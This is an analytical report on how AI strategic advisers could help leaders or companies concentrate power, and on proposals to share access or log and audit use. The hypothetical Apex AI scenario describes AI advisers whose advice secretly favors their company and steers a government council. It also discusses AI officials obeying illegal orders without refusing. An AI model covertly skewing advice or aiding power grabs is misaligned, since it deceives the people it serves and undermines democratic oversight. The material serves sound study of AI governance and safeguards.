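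Gans models agreement within an organization, building on the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of a strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. In the model, an organization makes three decisions. Each brings in revenue if it suits outside conditions, and more if it fits the other decisions. A strategist studies one of them and recommends a choice, which the manager in charge may follow or ignore.

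Let *ν*<sub>S</sub> be the chance that the strategist's choice is the right one for the outside world, *ν*<sub>P</sub> the chance that the manager's is, and *ρ* the chance that the manager follows the recommendation. If the strategist can impose the choice, it is right with probability *ν*<sub>S</sub>. If the strategist can only recommend it, the manager's decision is right with probability

*P* = *ρν*<sub>S</sub> + (1 − *ρ*)*ν*<sub>P</sub>.

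The advice therefore improves on the manager's own judgment by *ρ*(*ν*<sub>S</sub> − *ν*<sub>P</sub>). If managers follow the advice half the time, the organization gets half the benefit of the strategist's better judgment.

Gans gives two examples. When an AI plans a supply chain, it can back up its advice with plenty of data, and managers follow it 85% of the time. When it recommends whether to enter a new market, the data are thin and they follow it only 40% of the time. With Gans's numbers, the formula gives these chances of a right decision:

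| Decision | Managers decide alone | AI recommends | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 80% | 88.5% | 90% |
| New market | 60% | 64% | 70% |

Gans concludes that an AI needs formal authority least where its analysis is strongest, because people will follow it anyway. A fight over a constitutional court is more like a new market, since there are few precedents and much depends on judgment. If the numbers were similar, the leader would lose 60% of the benefit of the adviser's better judgment because other people didn't follow the advice.

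However, a leader with a private adviser can present the adviser's plan as their own. In the new-market example, managers follow a human strategist 80% of the time. If they followed the AI's plan equally often because they thought a person had written it, their chance of deciding correctly would rise from 64% to 68%. Van den Steen's theory also predicts that people will carry out a strategy better when it comes from a chief executive who controls the main decisions than from an outsider. Keeping the adviser secret could therefore make it more effective and harder to oppose.

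Gans made up these percentages to illustrate the model, and admits that the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive humans rests partly on stereotypes. In a later step, when managers follow a recommendation, Gans calculates its value from the managers' confidence instead of the AI's. This makes advice look less useful, but it is hard to reconcile with the formula above, in which a manager who follows the AI is right as often as the AI is.

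A political plan usually needs more than one person's agreement. If ten people must all agree, and each independently agrees 80% of the time, the plan goes ahead only about 11% of the time. If it needs only three of them, it goes ahead about 51% of the time. An adviser could therefore help a leader a great deal by finding a way to do without the other seven.

### When AI also does the work

Hadshar answers the objection about execution by arguing that AI may eventually do most or all human work, so that a small group could carry out huge projects with little help from anyone else. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that large has to convince the staff that the work is at least acceptable. Even a billionaire can't easily hire people for any task, because workers have particular skills and refuse some kinds of work,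 and organizations become inefficient when they grow too large. With capable enough AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing power and run more copies.

Cullen O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) consider what AI officials would mean for the US government in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. Human officials can refuse illegal orders, and they know that a later administration may prosecute them for obeying. Some also talk to Congress or journalists. Insiders exposed the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and, in Edward Snowden's case, surveillance programs. AI officials would by default neither refuse orders nor leak, and they might act so fast that courts could only offer a remedy afterwards. But O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

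If AI does supply the labor, most of the danger no longer comes from advice. A president with a million obedient AI officials could persecute opponents with only an ordinary lawyer's advice, while a president with human officials would still have to find orders they would obey, even with a superhuman adviser. Most of Rozenshtein's argument concerns obedience and speed, and it would hold even if AI never gave better advice than a good political consultant.

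Advice matters more before that, while the leader still depends on people and is trying to change that. An adviser could suggest which agency to automate first, how to present the layoffs as savings, and which lawsuits to settle before a judge can rule on the practice. Forethought is especially concerned about loyal AI staff in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Installing them would take a long series of decisions, and people could still refuse at each step.

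### Concentration without a coup

Power can become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Hadshar described a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with AI systems from big technology companies, and these systems favor candidates who approve of the companies' actions. Nobody has a job, so politicians compete to offer voters the most generous payments, and voters accept the arrangement because they are getting richer. A handful of people decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes.

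The 80,000 Hours profile gives a more detailed scenario about an invented company, Apex AI. The US government puts all AI development under a nine-seat council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Eventually the executives of Apex and its partner could seize the council, but they don't need to. Apex gets its way mostly because other people rely on advice that secretly favors it, and only partly because its own advice is better.

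Neither scenario has a single day on which the public can see that democracy has ended. But both depend on AI replacing a very large part of the workforce. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because citizens do the work and pay the taxes. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. Hadshar said in December 2025 that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would expect only moderate, historically familiar concentration of power. AI has become much more capable since then, but governments still depend on human workers.

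Qureshi doubted that people whose predecessors campaigned for decades for the vote would give up their political power because of an economic trend. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but thought that voting might come to decide very little. She also suggested that AI tools could help the majority organize faster than ever, which would make power harder to concentrate.

### Which steps have happened before?

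Leaders have long seized power without AI. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But 80,000 Hours notes that democracies have rarely slid all the way into dictatorship, and that mature democracies almost never have coups. Human advisers are therefore sometimes good enough to help someone seize power, but we can't tell from this record how many of the failed attempts would have succeeded with better advice.

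Emergency powers have a long history too. Abraham Lincoln spent money that Congress had not authorized during the Civil War, and Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in March 1933. According to Rozenshtein, more than 40 national emergencies were in force in 2025, and courts usually defer to the president in emergencies, with some famous exceptions.

Governments have also started to use AI for propaganda. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalized replies. The Chinese government reportedly used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. It is unclear how many people changed their minds as a result.

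The more dramatic steps are still conjecture. They include a party winning landslides because of a superhuman adviser, a company using one to defy a major state, and a president running the bureaucracy through a model of the president's own preferences. Presidents have used new technology to extend their control, but it hasn't always made people obey. The telegraph let Lincoln send battlefield orders from Washington to General George McClellan, but McClellan could still ignore them, as Rozenshtein acknowledged to Goldsmith.

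## What has been proposed to spread access to advisory AI?

If a leader has exclusive access to an AI adviser, the obvious response is to give the leader's rivals and overseers one that is just as good. Someone then has to decide who the rivals are, what they may ask and who else can read the answers. Most proposals are clearer about why access should spread than about these details, and by December 2026 governments had acted on very few of the proposals.

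### Forethought's order of preference

Forethought wants developers to release strategic capabilities to the public wherever possible. If a public release would cause too much misuse or disruption, developers should give trusted stakeholders the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. If developers don't share a capability at all, these stakeholders should at least be able to monitor every use of it through saved logs and transcripts.

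If the party leader's adviser were open to the public, any opposition lawyer could ask it how to defend the constitutional court. If only stakeholders had access, a few opposition legislators could ask on everyone else's behalf. If stakeholders could only monitor its use, nobody outside the leader's circle would get advice from it, but an auditor would see that the leader had asked a hundred questions about judges.

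Forethought's list of possible stakeholders includes the developer's board and many of its employees, auditors and regulators, officials and legislators from more than one party, trusted foreign governments, international organizations, journalists, civil society groups and academics. Giving them all the same access as a president would be demanding. A legislator would not have equal access with last year's chatbot, or with the newest model but a limit of twenty questions a day.

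Forethought wouldn't share every capability this widely. Terrorists could use a public model that designs weapons, so Forethought wants access to military capabilities to stay limited and several government bodies to oversee it. It would give hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems, so they have time to fix flaws before attackers find them. But much of the danger of strategic capabilities comes from only one person having them. Forethought thinks sharing them widely is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and most of them would benefit society. The same capabilities could do the work of lawyers, civil servants and think tank researchers.

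A single model may have all of these skills, so the scheme works only if developers can release some and withhold others. Anthropic's safeguards on hacking suggest that this is at least partly possible. Separating harmless strategic skills from dangerous ones is harder, because a system that can plan an election campaign can probably also help plan a coup.

A developer could instead block everyone from using a dangerous capability. Forethought warns that this is safe only if nobody can bypass the block. Otherwise, the one person who can, perhaps the chief executive, has the exclusive access that the block was meant to prevent.

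### Who counts as the opposition?

*AGI and the division of powers within government*, an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, consists almost entirely of questions that a sharing scheme would have to answer. Cowen imagined an AI well short of a "super-brain" that could still judge policies, plan campaigns and manage foreign affairs better than people can. He thought few problems would arise if everyone could use it, but that someone in government would have to allocate it if it were expensive or restricted.

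Cowen asked whether any member of the House of Representatives could use the advisory AI, and whether incumbents would then gain a major advantage over challengers. He also asked whether the president could call it a weapon and veto other people's access, and whether the president's rival in the next election would get access. He worried that a reckless legislator might pass its answers to a foreign power. In Britain, somebody would have to define "the party in opposition", and people might found a small party just to get access. A coalition partner might demand the same access as the prime minister, which would make coalitions more fragile.

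Forethought answers some of these questions. It lists legislators from several parties, and in one passage calls for representatives of all parties. If that means every registered party, Cowen's opportunists can register one. If it means parties with, say, 5% of the seats, a new movement gets no access until it has won that many without the adviser. Challengers who hold no office aren't on the list unless they qualify as members of civil society. Public release avoids all of these problems, which is another reason to prefer it.

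It is harder to decide who should hold the veto. Somebody must judge whether a capability is too dangerous to publish, and whoever does can also keep it from the opposition.

Secrets shared with a list of people that includes foreign officials and journalists will soon get out. But rivals also need to keep secrets from each other. Forethought wants several parties to monitor the use of dangerous capabilities. If the governing party were one of them, it could read the opposition's questions about how to save the court. A workable scheme would have to keep each party's questions from the others, perhaps by having an independent auditor read them in confidence.

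### Equal models and equal computing power for Congress

Jordan Ezra Fisher, a programmer with a doctorate in computational fluid dynamics, goes further than Forethought in trying to make the branches of government equal. The proposals are in *Rapid fire governance*, the sixth chapter of the short online book *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025). Fisher warns that some of the chapter's ideas are bad and rejects a few, but its demands for Congress are firm.

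Fisher argues that AI will help the executive more than Congress, because AI multiplies labor and the executive has far more staff. Every member of Congress should therefore have AI as strong as the executive's best, which should itself be at least as good as any other in the world. Congress as a whole should have as much computing power as the executive. Fisher wants a law to guarantee this, and notes that Congress can pass one because it controls federal spending.

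Giving Congress as much computing power as the executive wouldn't make individual legislators equal to the president. Suppose each branch has 1,000 units. Congress's 535 members would have about 1.9 units each. If the White House used 1% of the executive's units on one question, that would be 10 units, more than five times any member's share. Members of the same party could pool their shares, but the president's party could do that too. If it held 55% of the seats, the president's side would have 1,000 + 550 = 1,550 units and the opposition 450, or about 3.4 to 1. This is a milder version of the monopoly that Cowen feared when one party holds the presidency and both houses.

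A ratio of 3.4 to 1 may not matter much if both sides use the same model, since extra computing power often brings only modest gains. The bigger gap would be between legislators and everyone else. Fisher also wants open-source AI for citizens, with public training data as well as public weights. But he thinks it should probably be weaker than the best closed systems, so that nobody can use it to build weapons of mass destruction. Someone challenging a sitting legislator would then have a deliberately weaker adviser than the incumbent, who would have the world's strongest at public expense.

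Fisher would also let Congress see every input, output and piece of written reasoning from the executive's AI agents. AI inspectors that both branches had vetted for impartiality would read all of it. If the inspectors found unconstitutional behavior, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing power. Fisher thinks speed is essential because AI agents might do years of damage in a month. However, a congressional majority loyal to the president might never vote to suspend the payments, and a hostile one could threaten to suspend them over an ordinary budget dispute.

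Access this broad would also expose military and diplomatic secrets to any member who could read the records. Fisher partly addresses this problem in the chapter's discussion of audits of AI companies, where the auditor is an AI that forgets what it has seen if it finds nothing wrong. Congress might use a similar AI to inspect classified work and show members only the suspected abuses.

### Experts who answer to Congress

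Legislators also need people who can tell whether the executive's AI does what officials claim. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office for this purpose. It would have a permanent staff of technical experts, some with security clearances, and members of Congress could try out prototypes there in secure conditions. The majority and minority parties would each have their own staff and share some neutral staff. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share.

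This is one of the few clear answers to which parties get help. It suits a two-party Congress better than a nine-party parliament, and it again leaves out challengers.

The office would support a new approval process. Congress would list high-risk uses of AI, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations, and ban them by default. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a detailed description of it, including its safeguards, its test results and who could operate it. Congress would negotiate changes and then vote on an ordinary bill to allow only that system.

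Once the ban is law, a president who vetoes an approval bill keeps the ban in place. But a president could veto the original ban, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. O'Keefe also admits that a gridlocked, unpopular Congress may judge complex technology badly, but argues that the alternative is to trust the executive to supervise itself.

O'Keefe gives only examples of protected uses, but none of them covers a system that helps a president decide how to get around a court. The proposal would also allow testing and development without approval, and a president could learn a great deal from a prototype. O'Keefe recognizes that Congress would have to define testing carefully to prevent evasion.

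Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes more modest suggestions, including training for legislators and judges, custom software, and fellowships that bring technical experts into government. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology until Congress defunded it. These measures would help legislators use whatever AI they have but wouldn't entitle anyone to a better model.

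O'Keefe and two colleagues take up the same problem in a research agenda, mostly as questions. They ask whether AI could help members of Congress agree on new legislation fast enough to respond to abuses, and whether courts need AI tools sooner than other branches do. They also ask how to prevent a gap between the government's AI tools and those of ordinary citizens without giving everyone dangerous tools, but they don't yet have an answer.

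A legislature could also run its own AI. Tech Policy Press' *Could Congress Leverage AI to Help Restore Faith in US Democracy* proposes that Congress build a public platform using the large amount of data it produces. In France, according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, the government produced a model to help Parliament deal with amendments. Such a tool can save legislators a lot of reading, but they would be less wise to rely on it in a dispute with the government, which might be able to change it or take it away.

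### An adviser for every citizen

Some proposals would give AI to everyone rather than choose which parties get it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes an assistant that learns a citizen's views from past votes and conversations and helps decide how to vote on new questions. It needs to consult the citizen only when it isn't confident of the answer. *Constituency-sized AI congress*, a short forum post whose author hadn't yet researched the idea, would have such agents negotiate with one another, each arguing for one constituent's values. The constituents would then vote on the resulting compromises.

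Fisher proposes a personal AI that reads speeches, court rulings and executive orders directly and checks them for contradictions. It might detect that a pension reform also removes four judges. If millions of people used it, the leader's plan would be harder to disguise.

None of these assistants is a full strategic adviser. A citizen who knows that the pension bill is a trick still has to find allies, choose when to act and persuade a coalition partner. An assistant good enough to help with this could also help a challenger or a new party, without anyone having to decide whether they deserved help.

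To make all this thinking possible, Fisher proposes a "computational birthright", a guaranteed budget of computing power for every person. Fisher compares it to the brain, which everyone has. People could let an employer use their budget for a while, as they do with their brains, but they couldn't sell it or sign it away for good.

Citizens with small, equal budgets would find it hard to pool enough computing power to match someone who controls a large share. Suppose a country with 100 million citizens sets aside half of its computing power for these budgets. A leader who controls a data center with 5% of the national total then has the same computing power as 10 million citizens combined. An opposition party could ask its supporters to lend their budgets for a weekend, which Fisher's rule seems to allow, but it would have to persuade 10 million of them to match the leader.

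The citizens' proposals also raise problems over who could veto access and who could see private information. Someone has to run the computers, and a government that guarantees the budgets might be able to suspend them in an emergency. Personal assistants would hold a detailed record of each voter's political views, though no state secrets. If the leader's adviser could read those records, the leader could learn what voters think with little need for opinion polls.

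### Advice that rivals already share

Governments have long helped their opponents, and three arrangements come close to what the sharing proposals need. The Congressional Research Service, founded in 1914, studies bills and policies for members of both parties. American presidential candidates receive intelligence briefings, a practice Harry Truman began in 1952 by offering them to Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. In Britain, the opposition holds "access talks" with senior civil servants before an election, and first did so before the 1964 election.

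| Arrangement | Who gets help | What triggers it | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Every member and committee of Congress | A request, at any time | Congress, by changing the law or the budget |
| Intelligence briefings | Major presidential nominees | Nomination, by custom | The sitting president |
| Access talks | Main opposition parties | An approaching election and the prime minister's permission | The prime minister |

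The Congressional Research Service is the best precedent for spreading access to advisory AI. Members of the minority party can use it without permission from the president or the majority. Its staff keep members' questions confidential, which solves much of the problem of rivals reading one another's plans. But the service doesn't plan campaigns, and candidates challenging sitting members can't ask it for help. They can only read its reports, most of which have been public since 2018.

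The briefings do reach challengers, and candidates don't need a security clearance to get them. To protect secrets, they leave out the most sensitive matters, such as covert operations. But a rival may not want the help. Donald Trump said in 2024 that he would decline his briefings because opponents would accuse him of leaking what he heard. A candidate with access to a secret AI adviser might have the same fear.

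Access talks give the opposition only limited advice. Shadow ministers ask how departments work and describe the changes they would make. Civil servants may ask questions about the opposition's policies, but they don't normally comment on them. Ministers don't attend the talks or receive a report on them, so the government doesn't learn the opposition's plans from them.

Both the briefings and the talks require the consent of the incumbent, whom the recipients want to replace. Both have nevertheless lasted for decades, probably because they do the incumbent little harm and every party expects to be in opposition again. A leader who is trying to capture the constitutional court may not expect to return to opposition. An AI adviser would also help the opposition far more than a briefing on foreign threats does, so the incumbent would have a stronger reason to refuse.

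A law on advisory AI could combine features of all three. It could automatically give each candidate on the ballot, upon nomination, access to the same model and computing budget as the incumbent's campaign, and an independent office could keep the candidates' questions confidential. The law would still need a rule for candidates who run only to get the adviser. Existing election laws address a similar problem by requiring signatures or a deposit.

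### Rules for when access stays narrow

Even if only a few people can use the best adviser, others can restrict how they use it. Forethought recommends logging all use and having reviewers compare it with the user's official duties. For example, a justice ministry lawyer has a good reason to ask the government's system about the retirement age of judges, but the governing party's campaign manager doesn't. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent stakeholders if someone asks for help with a coup.

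The records are only useful if the person under scrutiny doesn't control them. Forethought notes in its policy ideas that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the company may be unable to report what a president asked. Forethought proposes requiring the government to keep full logs and treat them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, would also have more capacity to check AI in national security.

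O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could answer congressional subpoenas automatically or send committees updates in real time. Officials could then not delay for months while looking for a document. But the president's lawyers would probably claim that some of the records are privileged, and a machine can't settle that dispute on its own.

A leader could avoid the logs by running an open-weight model on a private computer. But the opposition could download the same model, so the logs mainly have to cover systems that outsiders can't get.

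Forethought would also limit an institution's AI to the institution's official purposes. A government system should serve the public rather than a party, and a company's system shouldn't help executives escape oversight by the board or shareholders. As with refusals, the leader could get around this limit by asking innocent questions, such as which version of the pension bill is most likely to pass.

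Other rules would protect the people the leader deals with. A system that talks to the coalition partner on the government's behalf should not mislead the partner or try to influence them in hidden ways. Forethought wants everyone who deals with such a system to be able to read its model spec, the document that sets out how it should behave. Forethought also suggests prioritizing defensive uses, such as asking how to make a coup less likely.

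Somebody has to interpret these rules when a case is unclear. If the system follows the intentions of whoever wrote them, the writer has too much power. If it obeys a committee, the committee could stage a coup of its own. If it goes only by the text, a clever user will find loopholes. Forethought has no full solution, but recommends testing the rules and the systems on a huge number of odd and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

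Contracts could make the rules harder to remove, since a government can't change a company's terms of service by itself, though it can pressure the company. O'Keefe describes how the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute about the use of AI in weapons and intelligence. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but a smaller company might have given in before the case reached a judge.

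### What legislatures could use by late 2026

Members of Congress have official access to AI, though not on the terms that Fisher or Forethought had in mind. The House adopted a policy on AI in September 2024. House staff may use Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. In March 2026, the Senate approved the same tools except Claude. Senate employees were each to receive a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT, in addition to Copilot, according to the announcement reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*.

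The two chambers did rather well on Cowen's first question, in that access doesn't depend on party or seniority. The most junior aide to a minority senator can have the same license as an aide to the majority leader.

*As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that Senate offices could use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the center of the AI safety debate. Senators were therefore discussing how to regulate systems that their own staff weren't allowed to try at work. Senators can pay for public models at home, but that doesn't give them access to restricted ones, and staff can't safely give sensitive documents to the public models.

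Licenses also often go unused. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) found in August that only about half of the House's 6,000 Copilot licenses were in use. Staff used AI mostly for speeches, constituents' letters, questions for hearings and draft amendments. One representative's office accidentally left Claude's introductory line in the public summary of an amendment to the defense bill. In a use closer to strategic advice, one aide had turned years of messages into a database of every journalist the aide had dealt with, using a personal Claude account.

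The House adopted AI rapidly partly to keep up with the executive branch. People familiar with the House's operations told The Washington Post that Congress can't oversee the executive effectively if it works more slowly. Offices also worry about keeping up with each other. A press secretary whose office had strict limits on AI complained that others had an unfair advantage because they could produce more opinion articles.

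Copilot in the House also refuses to criticize parties or politicians, an early example of a rule against partisan use. Such a rule is reasonable for a tax office, but in a legislature it restricts the opposition more than the governing party. Criticizing the government is a large part of the opposition's job, while the governing party can do much of its work by asking neutral questions about its own bills. House staff can use another approved chatbot for political work, so the rule does little harm so far, but it would seriously handicap the opposition if the restricted tool were also the best adviser.

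The House forbids staff to give chatbots sensitive information about constituents or to let AI finalize legislation. In theory, offenders could lose access or their jobs, or go to prison. Nobody The Washington Post interviewed knew of any formal punishment, and most staffers said they didn't know the rules.

Cowen's question about the states has a partial answer in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff. State senator Amber Hulse told the newspaper that she uses AI for almost everything, including research and drafting bills. Because such legislators have so few human advisers, public models may help them more than they help anyone in Washington.

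The executive's own privileges remain harder to examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* points out that agencies use internal processes to choose the "trusted partners" under the June 2026 executive order, and calls for published criteria. Without such criteria, an opposition senator who was refused partner status could not show that the refusal was unfair.

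An executive order already requires the US government's AI systems to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought supports these requirements and wants Congress to put them into law. But a truthful, neutral system can still advise a president on how to weaken a court. Forethought thinks the defense and intelligence bills offer the best chance of adding stronger rules, because Congress has to pass them every year.

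## Does wide access cancel the advantage or multiply the danger?

If the sharing proposals succeed, the opposition, the coalition partner, the judges and the newspapers will all have the same AI adviser as the party leader, so the leader will no longer have better advice than they do. But every other ambitious politician will have the adviser too, along with fraudsters and violent groups. Each attempt to grab power will be less likely to succeed, though more people may try.

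In a country with strong institutions, wide access probably makes a takeover less likely, provided those institutions use the advice about as well as their attackers do. The case for wide access is weaker where institutions are weak, and weaker still when the danger is fraud or violence rather than a takeover.

### How equal advice blocks a plan

With equal access, the opposition can tell on the day the government publishes a pension bill that the bill quietly removes judges. If both sides use the same model, the opposition's forecast of the leader's next move may also be close to the advice the leader is getting.

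Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) imagines tools that would give this kind of help to many people. One would produce a forecast as easily as a search engine produces links, and another would run hundreds of simulated futures for a proposed decision. A third would let a reader click on a politician's statement and see the likely motives behind it. Forethought expects these tools to create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that others know it. Legislators in the coalition partner's party might be willing to vote against the pension bill only if enough colleagues do the same. If they have all seen the same analysis of the bill, each can expect the others to understand what it does.

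Even with wide access, some important information would stay hidden. Forethought concedes that insiders would keep a large advantage, and that better public analysis would give them more reason to choose carefully what they reveal.

Csaszar and colleagues, who ran the Kickstarter tournament, expect something similar in business. If every investor can rank startups equally well, nobody profits from the ranking, and the advantage moves to firms that have private data, ask better questions or act on a forecast sooner. This is speculation, since the tournament tested only prediction. If they are right, wide access would remove only part of a governing party's advantage over the opposition, because the governing party would still have the ministries' files and control the parliamentary timetable.

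### Equal advice with unequal resources

The contest formula leads to the same conclusion. If side A and side B both become *s* times as effective, A's chance of winning is

*P* = *sR*<sub>A</sub> / (*sR*<sub>A</sub> + *sR*<sub>B</sub>) = *R*<sub>A</sub> / (*R*<sub>A</sub> + *R*<sub>B</sub>).

When everyone has the same adviser, the *s* cancels out and the chance of winning depends only on resources. A government with 60% of the resources wins 60% of the time if neither side has an adviser. If it alone has one that doubles its effectiveness, it wins 75% of the time, and if the opposition gets the same adviser, the figure returns to 60%. A fringe party with a tenth of the resources has a 10% chance whether no one has an adviser or everyone does.

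Even this may be too hopeful for the weaker side, because underdogs often win through their opponents' mistakes. A chess player who starts a rook down sometimes beats a careless opponent, but would almost never win if both players followed the same strong program. If good advice removes careless mistakes from politics, resources may count for more than they do now. For example, cubing both sides' resources in the calculation cuts the fringe party's chance from 10% to about 0.1%. Nobody knows whether politics would change in this way, and the adviser might also show underdogs tactics that no human had thought of.

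In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) makes a broader objection. Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of what companies and governments need people for. Kulveit asks whether giving everyone a faithful AI representative would protect them. In a purely illustrative starting point, individuals have 60% of the world's agency, and corporations and states have 20% each. Individuals would gain ground if they alone had such AI, but it would be strange if the AI companies and the US government went without it, and those organizations can also spend far more on computing power.

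Big companies can already hire better lawyers than the people who sue them, but Kulveit thinks unequal access to AI would put those people at a greater disadvantage. Both sides now think with human brains, so a clever person can outsmart a company whose best idea is whatever its best employee came up with. Kulveit expects the person to lose if they have a cheap model and the company runs the most expensive one at full power. Companies may also gain more from AI than people do, because they now lose information as it passes between departments, and AI systems with a common goal could share it easily. The AI systems representing millions of individuals would find it harder to work together because they would serve people who want different things.

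Kulveit admits there isn't yet a good theory of how much a difference in thinking power matters. Kulveit's research group tried to test this by having AI systems bargain with each other, but ran short of money. Others have since run such experiments, including Project Deal, in which the stronger model got better prices. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats these experiments as early evidence that the less capable agent predictably loses. The two remedies it discusses are a basic service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials might help someone selling a bicycle, who can turn down a buyer with a stronger agent and find another, but an opposition party has to deal with the government even if the government has the stronger AI. The paper also points out that personal agents could weaken online platforms'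 hold over their users, so they might reduce some inequalities while creating others.

Kulveit still thinks personal representatives help at the margin and are worth having. But people would also need institutions that protect their influence, including something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. This is a good reason to give the best advice to courts, legislatures and parties, which can act for many people at once, rather than rely on citizens' assistants alone. Giving them advice helps less when the leader is trying to capture the state itself.

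### More attempts, each with a smaller chance

Suppose that a leader with exclusive access has a 20% chance of capturing the state. With wide access, twenty people try, but each has only a 2% chance because their opponents are equally well advised. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 33%.

Each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed, yet the state is in more danger than before.

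The result depends heavily on each usurper's 2% chance. At 1.1%, the total chance would be 20%, the same as for the single leader. At 0.5%, it would be less than 10%. Wide access is therefore safer in this example if the defenders' adviser can roughly halve each usurper's chance.

The calculation also assumes that a leader with exclusive access will try to capture the state. If the chance of an attempt is only 50%, the risk from exclusive access falls to 10%. With wide access, some of the millions of users are bound to be ambitious. But would-be rulers of the same country are rivals, and each has a reason to expose the others. Anyone who succeeded would still face opponents with an equally good adviser and might not last long, whereas a leader with exclusive access would keep the advantage after winning.

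The attempts may not be independent either. If all twenty usurpers rely on the same legal loophole, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that any of them succeeds could be as low as 2%. One failed attempt might lead parliament to close the loophole, or it might weaken the courts and make the next attempt easier.

Fraudsters are different because they don't compete for a single prize. If a thousand of them get better at choosing victims, all thousand can profit. Violent groups are different again because a massacre, unlike an election result, can't be reversed later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that unskilled attackers might benefit most from AI that makes it easier to kill many people. He worries most about biology because biological attacks are so destructive and so hard to defend against. In such attacks,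 however, AI would mainly contribute technical knowledge, and a violent group with a superb plan but no weapon is much less dangerous.

Startups offer a rough comparison for what happens when more people can attempt something difficult. According to *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026), generative AI has led more people to start businesses, mostly on their own. The number of high-quality ventures has not grown in proportion, and teams still start most of them. If politics works the same way, wide access would create many more amateur plotters and only a few more serious ones. Unlike weak startups, which usually just close, incompetent plotters can still get people killed.

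### Does advice favor attack or defense?

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to win as an attacker compared with winning as a defender. The idea comes from military studies, and researchers now apply it to computer security. Nobody has measured the balance for political strategy, but a model from computer security helps show which factors matter.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers attackers who have to get past *n* separate defenses. If each defense fails with probability *p*, one attempt succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

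*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Lohn's main result is that a few more defenses, or slightly better ones, can make up for an enormous increase in the number of attacks. For instance, if each defense fails half the time, adding one more roughly offsets twice as many attacks.

A plan to capture the court might have to get past six checks: the coalition partner, the opposition, the second chamber, the judges, the press and the voters. A leader with a 20% chance overall gets past each check about 76% of the time, since 0.76⁶ is about 0.2. A usurper with a 2% chance overall gets past each about 52% of the time. If these two rates stay the same but the number of checks changes, the comparison between exclusive and wide access also changes.

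| Checks to get past | One attempt with an exclusive adviser | At least one success in twenty attempts with a shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 95% |
| 6 | 20% | 33% |
| 7 | 15% | 19% |
| 8 | 12% | 10% |

Wide access is much riskier than exclusive access in a country with three checks and slightly safer in one with eight. Strengthening each check has a similar effect to adding more. With six checks, wide access becomes the safer choice if the defenders' adviser reduces the usurpers' success rate at each check from 52% to 47%, a small improvement that a good adviser could plausibly provide.

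Political checks are less dependable than they are in this model. A country can't set up another constitutional court every time somebody threatens the first, the way a company can buy another firewall. The checks also depend on one another, since a leader who captures the court will find it easier to silence the press.

Lohn also models attackers who learn, so a defense they break stays broken. Defenders then have to detect and remove attackers before they get through. Suppose there are 15 defenses, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is still below 5%. But a party leader whose bill fails usually stays in office and tries again, even though everyone noticed the failure.

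The owner of a computer system can repair a flaw in it, but the opposition can't close a loophole that its adviser finds in the law on judges' retirement. That takes a parliamentary majority, which the leader controls. The opposition can still warn the judges and the voters, and any one of the checks may be enough to stop the leader's plan.

In other fields, the balance between attack and defense varies widely. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a review of military cases by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They found no general rule, though some technologies, such as missiles, probably favor the attacker. AI in biology may also favor the attacker, because even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model.

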